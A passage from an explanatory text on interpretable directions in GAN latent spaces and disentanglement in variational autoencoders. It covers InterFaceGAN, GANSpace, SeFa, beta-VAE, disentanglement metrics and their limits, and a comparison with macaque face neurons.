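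For each attribute, they kept the 10,000 faces with the highest scores and the 10,000 with the lowest. They then fitted a linear support vector machine, a kind of probe that separates two groups with a flat boundary, or hyperplane, to the latent codes of 70% of these faces. The direction for that attribute is the vector n perpendicular to the boundary, scaled to length one.

The method assumes that an attribute's score is λ(n · z), where λ is a positive number that sets how fast the score changes. An edit replaces z with

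z' = z + αn.

Because n · n = 1, this adds α to the projection and λα to the score. If the score measures age, for example, a positive α makes a face older and a negative α makes it younger.

To check the assumption, Shen and colleagues measured how often the boundary put a code on the correct side:

| Attribute | 6,000 held-out faces with extreme scores | The other 480,000 faces |
|---|---|---|
| Pose | 100.0% | 90.3% |
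| Smile | 96.9% | 78.5% |
| Age | 97.9% | 75.3% |
| Gender | 98.7% | 84.2% |
| Glasses | 95.6% | 80.1% |

The first column looks better partly because it includes only clear cases, drawn from the most extreme 4% of all the faces. The second column includes middle-aged people and half-smiles, where the scoring network is unreliable. The second column is also hard to judge for a rare attribute such as glasses, because always answering "no" would score well.

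These figures show that the attributes can be read from the code. To test whether the directions also control the image, the researchers moved codes along each one and looked at the faces. Moving along the pose direction turned heads gradually, although the boundary had been fitted only to separate left from right. In *InterFaceGAN*, a longer account of the method, Shen, Yang and colleagues (2020) also rescored 2,000 faces after editing and found that each direction raised the score of its own attribute. A direction can also match a property of the picture rather than the person. After labelling 4,000 flawed pictures by hand, the researchers found a "quality" direction that repaired some of the generator's mistakes.

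### Why ageing a face also made it more male

The directions for pose and smile were nearly at right angles to all the others, but those for age, gender and glasses were not:

| Pair | Cosine similarity of the directions | Correlation of the scores across generated faces |
|---|---|---|
| Age and gender | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Age and glasses | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Gender and glasses | 0.52 | 0.47 |

The two columns are close because, when z is a standard Gaussian, the correlation between n₁ · z and n₂ · z is exactly n₁ · n₂. If the generator makes older faces more likely to be male, and both scores are linear in z, the two directions cannot be at right angles. The longer study found similar correlations in the training photographs, where older men were more likely to wear glasses, so the generator had reproduced a pattern in its data.

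Moving a latent code a distance α along n₁ also changes its projection onto n₂ by α(n₁ · n₂). The dot product of the age and male directions is 0.49, so an age edit with α = 3 also moves the code 3 × 0.49 = 1.47 in the male direction.

Shen and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the part of n₁ that lies along n₂. If n₁ = (1, 0) and n₂ = (0.6, 0.8), then n₁ · n₂ = 0.6, and the corrected direction is

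n₁ − (n₁ · n₂)n₂ = (1, 0) − 0.6(0.6, 0.8) = (0.64, −0.48).

The new vector's dot product with n₂ is 0.384 − 0.384 = 0, so moving along it leaves the second attribute's projection unchanged. The vector has length 0.8, and scaling it to length one gives (0.8, −0.6). A step of length one in this direction raises the first attribute's projection by 0.8, so the same change in the first attribute now takes a step 1.25 times as long.

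In the researchers' examples, the original age direction tended to make faces male, while the corrected one barely changed their gender. To protect several attributes, one subtracts the part of n₁ that lies in the space their directions span. With age and gender protected, adding glasses did not make the face older or more masculine. But the correction protects only the attributes included in it. In one example from the longer study, the hair blended into the background, which had no direction of its own.

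Two directions can also affect each other's attributes unequally, which their cosine similarity does not show. Shen and colleagues found that moving along the glasses direction raised the age score considerably, while moving along the age direction hardly affected glasses. This may be because most faces start far from the glasses boundary, so a small move towards it does not add glasses.

### From Z to W

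In StyleGAN, which Karras, Laine and Aila introduced in 2019, a small eight-layer network first turns z into another code, w, which then goes to every convolutional layer of the generator. The space of these codes is called W. Training does not force W to have any particular distribution, whereas the codes in Z always form a Gaussian cloud that is equally wide in every direction.

If age and glasses are correlated in the training photographs, their directions in Z have to be less than 90 degrees apart to produce the correlation, because the cloud of codes there is round. In W the cloud can instead be stretched along a diagonal, so that most codes high in age are also high in glasses. The two directions can then still be at right angles, and an edit can move a code along one without moving it along the other.

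W can also have empty regions. If no child in the photographs wore glasses, one corner of a graph of age against glasses would be empty. A Gaussian distribution has no empty corner, so the codes that would have produced children with glasses must produce something else, which bends the boundaries between attributes. The learned mapping can straighten these boundaries by keeping codes out of that corner of W.

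The mapping can make W less entangled than Z, but doesn't guarantee it. Shen and colleagues found that hyperplanes separated attributes more accurately in W than in Z, and that almost all the directions in W were close to right angles to each other. Small edits worked about equally well in both spaces, but larger edits along the pose direction also changed the person's skin colour in Z and not in W.

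The researchers also used a face-recognition network to measure, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much an edit changed the person's identity. Age edits changed it less in W than in Z (0.28 versus 0.47), as did gender edits (0.40 versus 0.51). Pose edits changed it slightly more in W (0.46 versus 0.41).

Age edits in W still added glasses, even though the age and glasses directions were nearly at right angles. Shen and colleagues think StyleGAN had learned an age direction that already included glasses. The correction cannot help here, because the overlap it would subtract is almost zero. Even perfect right angles between fitted directions do not show that an edit changes only one attribute, so someone still has to check the images.

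Because w goes to every layer separately, an edit can also be limited to some of them. When the researchers changed w only in the first two of StyleGAN's 18 layers, the pose score rose by 0.42, compared with 0.51 when they changed it everywhere. For gender, the third and fourth layers alone accounted for 0.44 of 0.45. Changing the last ten layers hardly affected any of the five attributes. (Within a layer, one can go further and edit the style values of single channels.)

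Editing a real photograph first requires finding its latent code, because a GAN has no encoder to compute it. One method is to search for a code whose generated image matches the photograph, which took Shen and colleagues about three minutes per picture. Another is to train an encoder, which can estimate the code in less than a tenth of a second. The search preserved the person's identity better.

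### Finding directions without labels

InterFaceGAN can find a direction only for an attribute that has a classifier. Several methods from 2020 and 2021 instead derive candidate directions from the generator itself. A person then looks at what each direction does to the image and names it.

GANSpace, by Härkönen and colleagues, looks for the directions in which codes vary most. It draws many random codes z, computes w for each, and applies principal component analysis to the w vectors. This finds the unit vector v for which v · w has the greatest variance, then the one with the greatest variance among those perpendicular to it, and so on. The method would be useless in Z, where every direction has the same variance. For BigGAN, which has no W, it analyses the output of an early layer and then looks for the matching directions in the input.

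GANSpace is based on the idea that images probably vary most along the directions in which the latent codes vary most. In a StyleGAN2 trained on faces, the first two principal components changed gender and head rotation. But Vali and Bäckström (2024), in *Unsupervised Panoptic Interpretation of Latent Spaces in GANs Using Space-Filling Vector Quantization*, note that only about the first 100 of the 512 components cause noticeable changes. Principal components must also be at right angles to each other, even if the directions that control the attributes are not.

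SeFa, by Shen and Zhou, needs no sample of codes, because it works from the generator's weights. If the first layer computes Az + b, then moving the code by αn changes the layer's output by αAn, whatever z was. SeFa looks for the unit vectors n that make this change as large as possible, which means maximising

‖An‖² = nᵀAᵀAn.

The solutions are the eigenvectors of AᵀA with the largest eigenvalues. Each eigenvalue is the square of the factor by which the layer stretches that direction. If A multiplies the first coordinate by 3 and the second by 1, the eigenvalues are 9 and 1, and SeFa ranks the first coordinate highest.

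A direction that the first layer shrinks to nothing cannot affect the image, so it makes sense to start with the directions that layer stretches. But a large change in the first layer isn't necessarily meaningful, because later layers can weaken it or turn it into a mixture of several attributes.

Voynov and Babenko (2020), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in the GAN Latent Space*, look for directions whose effects are easy to tell apart. They start with K directions, d₁ to d_K, and a second network called the reconstructor. At each training step, they choose a random code z, a direction k and a distance ε between −6 and 6. The reconstructor receives the images G(z) and G(z + εd_k) and predicts both k and ε. Training adjusts the reconstructor and the directions together to minimise

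error in predicting k + 0.25 × |ε − predicted ε|,

while the generator stays fixed.

If two directions both change a face's age and hair, the reconstructor will often mistake one for the other. It is more accurate if one direction changes only age and the other only hair, so training should separate the two changes. The second term prevents a direction from turning every picture into the same one, since the reconstructor could identify the direction from that picture but could not estimate how far the code had moved. The directions must also have length one, because very long vectors cause the same kind of collapse.

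Voynov and Babenko's method found a direction in BigGAN that removes the background and leaves the object, a change nobody had thought to label. They used this direction to generate outlines of objects automatically, then trained another network on those outlines to find the main object in real photographs.

Lu, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Disentangled Manifolds in GANs*, extended the method by making two edits in a row and keeping shifts of the same kind close together. The measured change between successive pictures fell from 179 to 100 for anime faces, but only from 412 to 403 for photographs of faces. They interpret smaller changes as smoother edits, though weaker edits would also produce smaller changes.

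*LatentCLR* (Yüksel, Simsar and colleagues, 2021) compares changes inside the generator rather than finished pictures. It applies each of K edits to a batch of codes and records how the activations of an intermediate layer change. If h(z) is that layer's output for code z, the effect of edit k on z is h(z after edit k) − h(z). Training makes the effects of the same edit on different codes point in similar directions, and the effects of different edits point in different directions. An edit that adds grass should then change the activations in a similar way for every picture, and in a different way from an edit that zooms in.

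### Do people find the directions meaningful?

A direction can be easy to tell apart from others but hard to name. Voynov and Babenko had eleven people with experience in machine learning or computer vision judge each direction on ten random codes. A direction counted as interpretable if it had a consistent effect and changed a single factor that was easy to interpret. The table shows the average share of interpretable directions for three kinds of direction in four generators.

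| Directions | Handwritten digits | Anime faces | Celebrity faces | ImageNet (BigGAN) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Single coordinates of z | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.66 |
| Learned | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.69 |

For anime faces, the reconstructor could identify the learned directions 99% of the time, but the raters found only 26% of them interpretable. With random directions in the same generator, the reconstructor was right 85% of the time and the raters found none interpretable. For celebrity faces, learned directions were barely better than random ones.

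The second row is evidence about whether single coordinates are special compared with other directions. There is no reason to expect this in a plain GAN, because a Gaussian distribution looks the same after any rotation and the first layer's weights can compensate for the rotation. The results for the digit and anime generators fit this argument, but those for BigGAN do not, since 66% of its coordinates passed. One likely reason is that BigGAN sends different parts of the code to different layers, so rotating the code would mix coordinates that feed different layers.

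In BigGAN, learning the directions still helped because it found a wider range of effects. Among the directions that people could interpret, the random ones mostly changed geometry, always by zooming, and the single coordinates mostly changed colour or texture. The learned directions were spread more evenly across geometry, colour and texture. The share of interpretable directions rose from 30% with 15 directions to 69% (83 directions) with 120, although larger sets also tend to contain duplicates.

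Yüksel and colleagues used a looser test, in which 100 people judged edits to BigGAN's pictures of bulbuls, a type of bird. They report that participants found over 80% of the 32 directions meaningful, but that figure counts "maybe" answers. Participants answered "yes" for about 14 directions on average, or 45%. A direction could also count as meaningful if it changed more than one thing.

Vali and Bäckström ran the most direct comparison, a test with 20 raters that covered GANSpace, SeFa, LatentCLR and their own method. Their method fits a chain of line segments through the codes in W. Neighbouring points on the chain produce similar pictures, so if two neighbours differ only in whether the person wears a hat, the segment between them is a candidate "hat" direction. Unlike principal components, the segments do not have to be at right angles to each other.

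Each rater saw edits of five faces from a set of 100 random StyleGAN2 faces. They ranked the methods by how convincingly each made the intended change while keeping everything else the same, especially the person's identity. Vali and Bäckström's directions ranked highest for smile, hair colour, age, baldness and race, and about equal to GANSpace's for rotation and SeFa's for gender. This is moderate evidence at best, since the researchers were testing their own method. They also chose which of SeFa's first 25 directions to use, because nobody had named them.

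Automatic scores of what a direction changes depend heavily on how the test is done. In the same study, Vali and Bäckström moved codes 20 steps each way and recorded which of seven attributes changed in line with the steps. GANSpace's "smile" direction was associated mostly with age (0.53) and hardly at all with smiling (0.005). But when Yüksel and colleagues moved codes along a GANSpace smile direction, the average smile score rose from 0.74 to 0.99 one way and fell to 0.05 the other. The two studies used different classifiers and moved the codes by different amounts, so a direction that works well over a short distance could still fail over a long one.

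### Are attributes really straight lines?

Editing with any of the fixed directions above assumes that moving along one straight line changes an attribute in the same way for every image. Shen and colleagues found that this does not hold over long distances. When α was large enough, an image edited for gender no longer seemed to show the same person.

The geometry of Z partly explains this. For a random code z, n · z follows a standard Gaussian, so it lies between −2 and 2 about 95% of the time and beyond ±5 less than once in a million. If α is 8, the edited code z + αn is usually in a region that training almost never reached. As α grows further, αn outweighs the rest of the code, so edits of different faces all approach the same picture.

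Vali and Bäckström measured the drift in W with a face-recognition network, where 1 means the same identity. They averaged the scores over steps of increasing size:

| Direction | Steps 1–4 | Steps 9–12 | Steps 17–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender (GANSpace) | 0.85 | 0.39 | 0.08 |
| Gender (SeFa) | 0.94 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| Rotation (LatentCLR) | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Hair colour (Vali and Bäckström) | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.83 |

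An edit that did nothing would score 1 at every distance, so a high score does not always mean success. Vali and Bäckström attribute LatentCLR's good result for rotation to smaller changes in the face than the other methods make.

Even a short edit can fail if the right direction depends on the latent code it starts from. Suppose an attribute's score were z₁ × z₂. Increasing z₁ would raise the score where z₂ is positive and lower it where z₂ is negative. Almost every code would have a direction that increases the attribute, but no single direction would work for all of them.

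LatentCLR allows for this. Besides fixed directions, it can learn a matrix M and edit each code by

z' = z + α Mz/‖Mz‖,

so that the direction depends on z. In the example, a matrix that swaps the two coordinates gives (z₂, z₁), which is the direction of steepest increase at every point. A third version replaces the matrix with a small neural network. In StyleGAN2, this version found three different kinds of smile.

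Yüksel and colleagues found that fixed directions were enough to zoom, rotate and remove the background in BigGAN images. Edits learned from pictures of bulbuls also worked on very different subjects. One edit that made a bulbul sit on its branch made a bulldog sit down or stand up. Vali and Bäckström found directions from pictures of wolves and cats that also worked on dogs, although not every direction worked for every species. Their "hat" direction, which came from pictures of men, also put hats on women, but a different kind of hat.

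Correlations in the training data can also distort the results of a method, even one that can follow curves. Smiling and gender were unrelated in the celebrity photographs used to train the Progressive GAN, but they were correlated in the photographs used to train StyleGAN. StyleGAN was therefore trained on fewer examples of some combinations, and a probe fitted to the pictures it generates may mix the two attributes.

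Shen and colleagues suggest non-linear edits to fix the failures at long distances, and later methods do follow curved paths. But recomputing the direction at each step doesn't by itself separate attributes. Voynov and Babenko report that an earlier method by Ramesh and colleagues, which recomputes the direction this way, usually changed several things at once, such as lighting and geometry.

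## Why do single coordinates of a VAE sometimes match single factors?

Researchers usually have to search a trained GAN to find a direction that controls an attribute. In a variational autoencoder (VAE), single coordinates of the latent code sometimes already control one attribute each. For example, one coordinate may turn a face from left to right while another changes the hair. This is surprising because the codes follow a standard Gaussian, which is unchanged by rotation, so nothing in their distribution distinguishes the coordinates from other directions.

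Researchers who study VAEs call the properties that vary between images "factors". They often use images drawn by a program. The factors are the program's settings, such as an object's position and size, so researchers can compare a code with the true values.

### What β changes

Write q(z|x) for the small Gaussian cloud of codes that a VAE's encoder produces for an image x, with mean μ and standard deviation σ in each coordinate, and p(x|z) for the probability that the decoder gives the image when it starts from code z. Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*, added a multiplier β to the training objective, so that training maximises

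E[log p(x|z)] − β · KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)).

The first term is high when the decoder reconstructs the image well. The second, the KL divergence, measures how much the image's cloud differs from the prior p(z), which is the standard Gaussian. Setting β to 1 gives an ordinary VAE. For these clouds, the divergence is a sum over coordinates of

½(μ² + σ² − log σ² − 1).

A coordinate with μ = 0 and σ = 1 has no KL penalty, but it carries no information about the image. If the encoder sets the coordinate more precisely, with σ = 0.1, the penalty is about 1.8, which is then multiplied by β. This precision lowers the total loss only if it improves the reconstruction term by more than 1.8 at β = 1, or by more than 7.2 at β = 4. A higher β therefore leaves fewer coordinates in use and makes them noisier. *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (2018) describes this as narrowing an information bottleneck.

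Raising β makes reconstructions blurrier. Factors that change only a few pixels may disappear from the code, because encoding them improves the reconstruction too little. Higgins and colleagues also found that disentanglement improves as β rises, then gets worse. If the bottleneck leaves fewer usable coordinates than there are factors, those coordinates have to mix factors.

### Shapes and faces

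To measure disentanglement, Higgins and colleagues made 737,280 pictures, now called dSprites, that cover every combination of 3 shapes (heart, oval and square), 32 horizontal and 32 vertical positions, 6 sizes and 40 rotations. Their test uses pairs of pictures that share the value of one factor and differ at random in the others. They average the absolute difference between the two codes over many pairs, and a linear classifier predicts the shared factor from this average. If one coordinate encodes size, it will differ little between pictures of equal size.

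With β = 4, the classifier was right 99.2% of the time, compared with 61.6% for an ordinary VAE and 44.1% for an untrained one. Independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent coordinates, scored 42.0%, so independence alone does not make coordinates match factors. In the β-VAE, two of the ten coordinates encoded position, one encoded size, and two encoded rotation, roughly as a sine and a cosine.

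Higgins and colleagues trained a β-VAE with β = 250 on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, and found separate coordinates for head rotation, emotion and hairstyle. An ordinary VAE mixed head rotation with emotion, glasses and gender. But the β-VAE didn't separate every factor either. One of its coordinates changed age and gender together, turning an elderly man into a younger woman. CelebA has no true factor values to compare with the codes, so the evidence on faces consists of selected pictures.

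### Why the axes are not arbitrary

If the encoder could produce clouds of any shape, the objective would not favour any set of axes. One could rotate every code and have the decoder undo the rotation before generating the image. The reconstructions and the KL divergence would stay the same, because the prior is the same in every direction. Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, prove this and point out that the usual encoder breaks the symmetry. It outputs only one variance per coordinate, so the covariance matrix of each cloud is diagonal and the cloud can be stretched only along the coordinate axes. Rolínek et al. assume that VAEs have this restriction because it makes computation easier, which is the "accident" in their title.

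In one of their examples, a decoder turns two coordinates, x and y, into three pixel values:

4x + y, −3x + y and 5x − y.

Noise in the code then adds an average squared error of 50σₓ² + 3σᵧ² to the pixels, because 4² + 3² + 5² = 50 and 1² + 1² + 1² = 3. When the coordinates are fairly precise, the KL penalty for that precision depends only on the product σₓ²σᵧ². If we fix this product at 1, the smallest possible error is 2√(50 × 3), or about 24.5, which occurs when x is precise and y is noisy.

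After a 45-degree rotation of the code, the error becomes 30.5σₓ² + 22.5σᵧ², and its minimum is 52.4. Both coordinates now affect the pixels strongly, so noise in either one adds considerable error. The original axes are also slightly short of optimal, because their effects on the pixels, (4, −3, 5) and (1, 1, −1), are about 109 degrees apart. Turning the code by about 5 degrees makes these effects perpendicular and lowers the minimum to 23.2.

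In a real decoder, a coordinate's effect on the pixels depends on the code. The Jacobian J lists these effects at a given code, with one column for each coordinate. Rolínek and colleagues prove that, in a simplified version of the training problem, the columns are perpendicular at every optimum. They compare this to principal component analysis (PCA), whose axes are also perpendicular. In the linear case, the mechanism cannot separate two factors that affect the pixels equally strongly and in perpendicular directions, because every rotation of them gives the same error.

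They tested the explanation on dSprites by training a β-VAE with a full covariance matrix, which allows clouds of any orientation:

| Model | Disentanglement (0 to 1) | Distance from right angles |
|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.33 | 0.76 |
| Ordinary VAE | 0.21 | 1.08 |
| β-VAE with full covariance | 0.12 | 1.73 |
| Autoencoder without noise | 0.09 | 1.62 |
| Random decoder | – | 1.86 |

Removing the diagonal restriction eliminated most of the β-VAE's advantage, as the theory predicts. The β-VAE's own score of 0.33 is still low.

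Allen (2024), in *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation*, replaces the earlier approximations with an exact condition. Let Σ be the covariance of an image's cloud and s² the variance of the noise that the model assumes in the pixels. The best possible cloud satisfies

Σ⁻¹ = I + (1/βs²) · E[JᵀJ − C],

where I is the identity matrix, C depends on the decoder's curvature and its reconstruction error, and E averages over the cloud. The off-diagonal entries of JᵀJ are the dot products between different coordinates' effects on the pixels. A diagonal Σ can meet the condition only if the off-diagonal entries on the right are zero too, which favours effects at right angles.

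But only the average has to be diagonal, and the two terms inside it could cancel out. Allen suggests that this may be why VAEs disentangle unreliably. A higher β makes the clouds wider, so the condition applies to more of the latent space. In Allen's experiments on dSprites, disentanglement broadly increased with β when the covariance was diagonal, but showed no clear trend when it was full. Gradually lowering β from 1 to 0.001 during training gave both sharp pictures and good disentanglement.

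Disentanglement, as Allen defines it, requires each coordinate to control a statistically independent component of the generated images. For this, the coordinates must change the image in directions at right angles to each other, and the strength of one coordinate's effect must not depend on the values of the others. Even simple pictures can violate the second condition, since moving a large square one step to the right changes more pixels than moving a small one.

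### Why images alone cannot identify the factors

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that no method can recover the true factors of every possible data set from images alone. The simplest case has two independent factors that follow standard Gaussians, such as z₁ for an object's width and z₂ for its brightness. We can define two new coordinates,

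u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2,

which are also independent standard Gaussians. Suppose one program draws pictures from z₁ and z₂. A second program starts from u₁ and u₂, works out the corresponding width and brightness, and draws the same pictures with the same probabilities. Yet each of its settings changes both width and brightness. No number of pictures can reveal which program drew them, so a method that returns z₁ and z₂ is right about the first program and wrong about the second.

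The theorem extends this to any independent factors whose joint distribution has a density. If the factors are uniform, for example, one can convert each to a Gaussian, rotate, and convert back. The new coordinates have the same distribution as the old ones, but each depends on all the original factors.

This is compatible with the diagonal-covariance explanation. A VAE would receive the same pictures from either program, so it would favour the same axes, those whose effects on the pixels are at right angles. Whether these axes match width and brightness depends on the pictures. Locatello and colleagues therefore argue that a method needs inductive biases, or built-in preferences for some solutions, that suit the data. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) adds that the theorem does not account for any special structure in real images, so some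 methods may still succeed in practice.

### Scoring the match between coordinates and factors

Eastwood and Williams proposed three scores in 2018 for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness, together called DCI. Researchers train a model to predict each factor from the code and record how important each coordinate is for each prediction. Let p_j be the share of one coordinate's total importance that belongs to factor j. The coordinate's disentanglement is

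D = 1 − H, where H = −Σ p_j log p_j.

The base of the logarithm is the number of factors, so the entropy H lies between 0 and 1. With two factors, a coordinate with importances of 0.9 and 0.1 has H = 0.14 + 0.33 = 0.47 and scores 1 − 0.47 = 0.53. It would score 1 if it mattered for only one factor and 0 if it mattered equally for both. The overall score gives more weight to coordinates with more total importance.

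The score depends on how many factors the data set has. If there were five factors and the coordinate had no importance for the other three, the base of the logarithm would be 5 and the same coordinate would score 0.80.

Completeness applies the same calculation to each factor, using each coordinate's share of the importance for that factor. It is 1 if only one coordinate matters for the factor. A polysemantic coordinate therefore has low disentanglement, while a distributed concept has low completeness. For example, if the β-VAE's two coordinates for rotation each mattered only for rotation, both would have a disentanglement of 1. But if they were equally important and the other eight coordinates contributed nothing, rotation's completeness would be only 0.70. Informativeness measures how accurately the factors can be predicted from the code.

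Other metrics give very different numbers. Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, scored the same β-VAEs on dSprites with five metrics, averaging over ten random seeds:

| Metric | What it measures | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| BetaVAE score | Accuracy of a linear classifier that identifies the shared factor | 0.82 |
| FactorVAE score | A similar test that uses a majority vote | 0.65 |
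| DCI disentanglement | Whether each coordinate matters for only one factor | 0.19 |
| Mutual information gap (MIG) | How much more the best coordinate reveals about a factor than the second-best | 0.11 |
| SAP score | The same kind of gap, measured by prediction error | 0.05 |

The BetaVAE score, the test from the 2017 study, is lenient because it averages over many pairs. A coordinate can depend on several factors and still help the classifier, as long as its average difference is reliably smaller when the pairs share one of those factors. MIG is strict because it penalizes spreading a factor across coordinates. If two coordinates are equally informative about rotation, the gap for rotation is zero, even if both encode nothing else. Similar codes can therefore score 99% on the BetaVAE metric and 0.2 on MIG.

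Locatello and colleagues compared these five metrics and a sixth, modularity, which also measures whether each coordinate depends on at most one factor. The first five ranked models similarly on dSprites but agreed only mildly on some other data sets. MIG and DCI disentanglement agreed closely with each other, as did the BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores. All six metrics measure what someone can read from the encoder's codes, not whether changing a coordinate changes only one factor in the decoder's picture.

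### How much depends on the random seed?

Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models to see how reliably VAEs disentangle. They used six methods, including β-VAE, on seven data sets, with six penalty strengths per method and 50 random seeds per strength. The seed determines the initial weights and other random choices in training.

The choice of method explained 37% of the variation in scores on average. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the remaining 41% came from the random seed. A run with a good seed and a poor setting could often score higher than one with a bad seed and a good setting. A published picture of a well-disentangled code may therefore reflect a lucky seed as much as a good method.

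The researchers also found no reliable way to identify the lucky runs without labels. Neither reconstruction error nor KL divergence was useful for predicting the disentanglement scores. The researchers then chose the best setting with one random seed and tested it with another. On the same data set and metric, the chosen setting did at least as well as a randomly chosen model in 80.7% of trials. When they redrew both the data set and the metric at random, this fell to 54.9%.

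The penalties also did not guarantee independent representations. Stronger penalties generally made the randomly sampled codes less correlated, but in most methods they made the mean codes, which researchers normally use as the representation, more correlated. Higher disentanglement scores also did not reliably help a classifier learn from fewer examples, though Locatello and colleagues caution that this could change with models that disentangle more consistently.

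### Ways around the impossibility theorem

One response to the theorem is weak supervision, which gives the method some information but not full labels. For example, the method could receive pairs of pictures that differ in one unnamed factor. If only the width differs, z₁ changes and z₂ does not, while u₁ and u₂ both change. A method that favors codes in which fewer coordinates change can reject the rotated code.

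Another approach is to use an auxiliary variable, something recorded with each image, such as where it was taken. Suppose width and brightness are independent and each has a variance of 1 indoors, but the variance of brightness is 4 outdoors. Then u₁ and u₂ are uncorrelated indoors but have a correlation of −0.6 outdoors. Requiring independent coordinates in both places rules out this rotation. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that such information can identify the factors but note that it is not always available.

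Recent theory tries to avoid assuming that factors are statistically independent by restricting how they can affect an image. *Mechanistic Independence* (2025) gives conditions for identifying factors without assumptions about their statistics. Simon and colleagues assume that different factors always change the image in directions at right angles to each other, along with a technical condition on how the factors interact. They prove that if every combination of factor values is possible, the factors can be recovered, apart from their order and scale, even when they are correlated.

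Their example of a ball on a field shows why right angles alone do not determine the coordinates. We can describe the ball's position by two perpendicular distances, x and y, or by its distance and angle from the centre. In either case, changing one coordinate moves the ball at right angles to the direction it moves when the other changes. But if the field is rectangular, the largest possible distance from the centre depends on the angle, so some combinations of distance and angle are impossible. All combinations of x and y are possible, so the theorem selects x and y.

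Simon and colleagues can drop the requirement about combinations if the factors are statistically independent and at most one is Gaussian. Allen proves a related result that allows several Gaussian factors but, in the linear case, requires each factor to affect the image with a different strength.

Simon and colleagues tested their theory on 720 normalising flows, which are invertible networks that turn random noise into data. Like VAEs, flows favour independent coordinates, but ordinary flows failed to recover the factors. Flows trained with an added penalty when the coordinates' effects on the data were not at right angles often recovered the factors nearly perfectly, even when the factors were correlated. The data were simulated to meet the theorem's assumptions, so these experiments do not establish how well the penalty would work on photographs.

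They also gave a β-VAE a more flexible encoder whose clouds could take shapes other than axis-aligned Gaussians. DCI disentanglement fell from 0.19 to 0.10 on dSprites and from 0.53 to 0.18 on 3DShapes, a set of artificial 3D scenes. This supports the earlier result with full covariance. But the ordinary β-VAE's scores on 3DShapes had a standard deviation of 0.30 across ten seeds, so the diagonal restriction does not make disentanglement reliable.

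Simon and colleagues present their theorem as a challenge to the view that disentanglement without supervision is impossible. Their theorem does not contradict the 2018 theorem, which covers arbitrary data, because it applies only to data that meet certain conditions. Photographs of faces may not meet these conditions. Smiling and ageing both deepen the lines around the eyes, so their effects on the pixels are probably not at right angles. And if a collection contains no children with glasses, it lacks one combination of factor values. As recently as December 2025, *Towards Unsupervised Causal Representation Learning via Latent Additive Noise Model Causal Autoencoders* described the related problem of identifying causally linked factors without supervision as an open challenge.

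*Overlooked Implications of the Reconstruction Loss for VAE Disentanglement* (2022) attributes the success of VAEs to the data instead of to special algorithmic choices. It argues that the pixel differences between images happen to correlate with the factors that researchers chose. The experiments with more flexible encoders contradict the claim that the algorithm is not responsible, since disentanglement fell on the same data. But the claim about pixel differences fits the diagonal-covariance explanation well. VAE training favours axes that suit the pixels, and the designers of dSprites deliberately made each step in position, size or rotation change the pixels as little as possible.

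### Comparing VAE coordinates with neurons in a monkey's brain

If a brain learned a similar code, single neurons might match single coordinates of a β-VAE. In *Unsupervised deep learning identifies semantic disentanglement in single inferotemporal neurons*, Higgins, Chang and colleagues (2020) tested this with existing recordings from 159 neurons in macaques that had viewed 1,100 photographs of faces. The neurons were in area AM, a region of the inferotemporal cortex that responds to faces. The researchers trained β-VAEs on the same collection of faces and compared each neuron's average firing rate with the coordinates. For example, one neuron was sensitive to hair thickness and another to smiling.

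Their main measure, alignment, is the same as completeness. It is high when a single coordinate explains most of what the code can predict about a neuron. Several neurons can match the same coordinate without lowering the score, so high alignment does not mean that each factor has only one neuron.

To estimate the highest score they could expect, the researchers compared the neural data with subsets of itself. The β-VAE's scores did not differ reliably from this ceiling (p = 0.43), though this does not prove that the scores and the ceiling were equal. As in the rotation tests on classifiers, the researchers replaced the neurons with linear combinations of neurons. Alignment fell significantly, so the β-VAE's coordinates matched the recorded neurons better than arbitrary mixtures of them. β-VAEs that scored higher on a label-free measure of disentanglement aligned better with the neurons.

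The β-VAE had higher average alignment than every alternative the researchers tried, including an ordinary VAE, an autoencoder, PCA, independent component analysis, the classifier VGG, and a classifier built from the β-VAE's own encoder. It also did better than a hand-designed model of faces that earlier work had used to explain the same kind of neuron. The researchers reduced larger codes to at most 50 coordinates to make the comparison fair.

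They also reconstructed faces from the recordings. They left 62 of the faces out of the β-VAE's training and used other faces to find the neuron that best matched each coordinate. They then predicted 12 coordinates from 12 neurons, one for each, and passed the predicted code to the decoder. The resulting faces looked more recognisable than those from the autoencoder and the ordinary VAE, which needed twice as many neurons.

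This is better evidence for a match between individual neurons and coordinates than the brain scans described earlier, because the recordings came from single cells. But it covers one brain area and one kind of object, and the researchers only suggest that the same mechanism may apply to other areas and objects. The results are also correlational. The researchers could read a face's attributes from a few neurons, but they did not stimulate or silence any neurons to test whether the monkeys' brains use them that way. The match also doesn't show that brains learn by the same objective as a β-VAE, since a different learning process could produce similar axes.

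## Do image generators also have single channels that control one thing?

A GAN turns its latent code into a picture through many convolutional layers, which consist of channels, as a classifier's layers do. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau and colleagues tested whether single channels in these layers match objects such as trees and tables, and whether switching channels off removes those objects and switching them on adds them.

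### Matching channels to objects

"GAN Dissection" examined Progressive GANs that each generate one kind of scene, such as dining rooms or churches. As with classifiers, IoU measures how well the region where a channel fires matches an object. Nobody has labelled the generated pictures, so a segmentation network marks the objects in them. Each pair of channel and object has its own threshold for firing, chosen so that firing gives the most information about where the object is. With classifiers, the thresholds were instead set so that every channel fired on the same share of positions.

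In one layer of the dining-room generator, 31 of the 512 channels matched tables or parts of tables. One of these, channel 65, had an IoU of 34%, even though the tables it matched differed in colour, material, shape and viewpoint. In one layer of a living-room generator, 65 of the 512 channels matched sofas. So individual channels do match objects, but neither tables nor sofas have a single dedicated channel.

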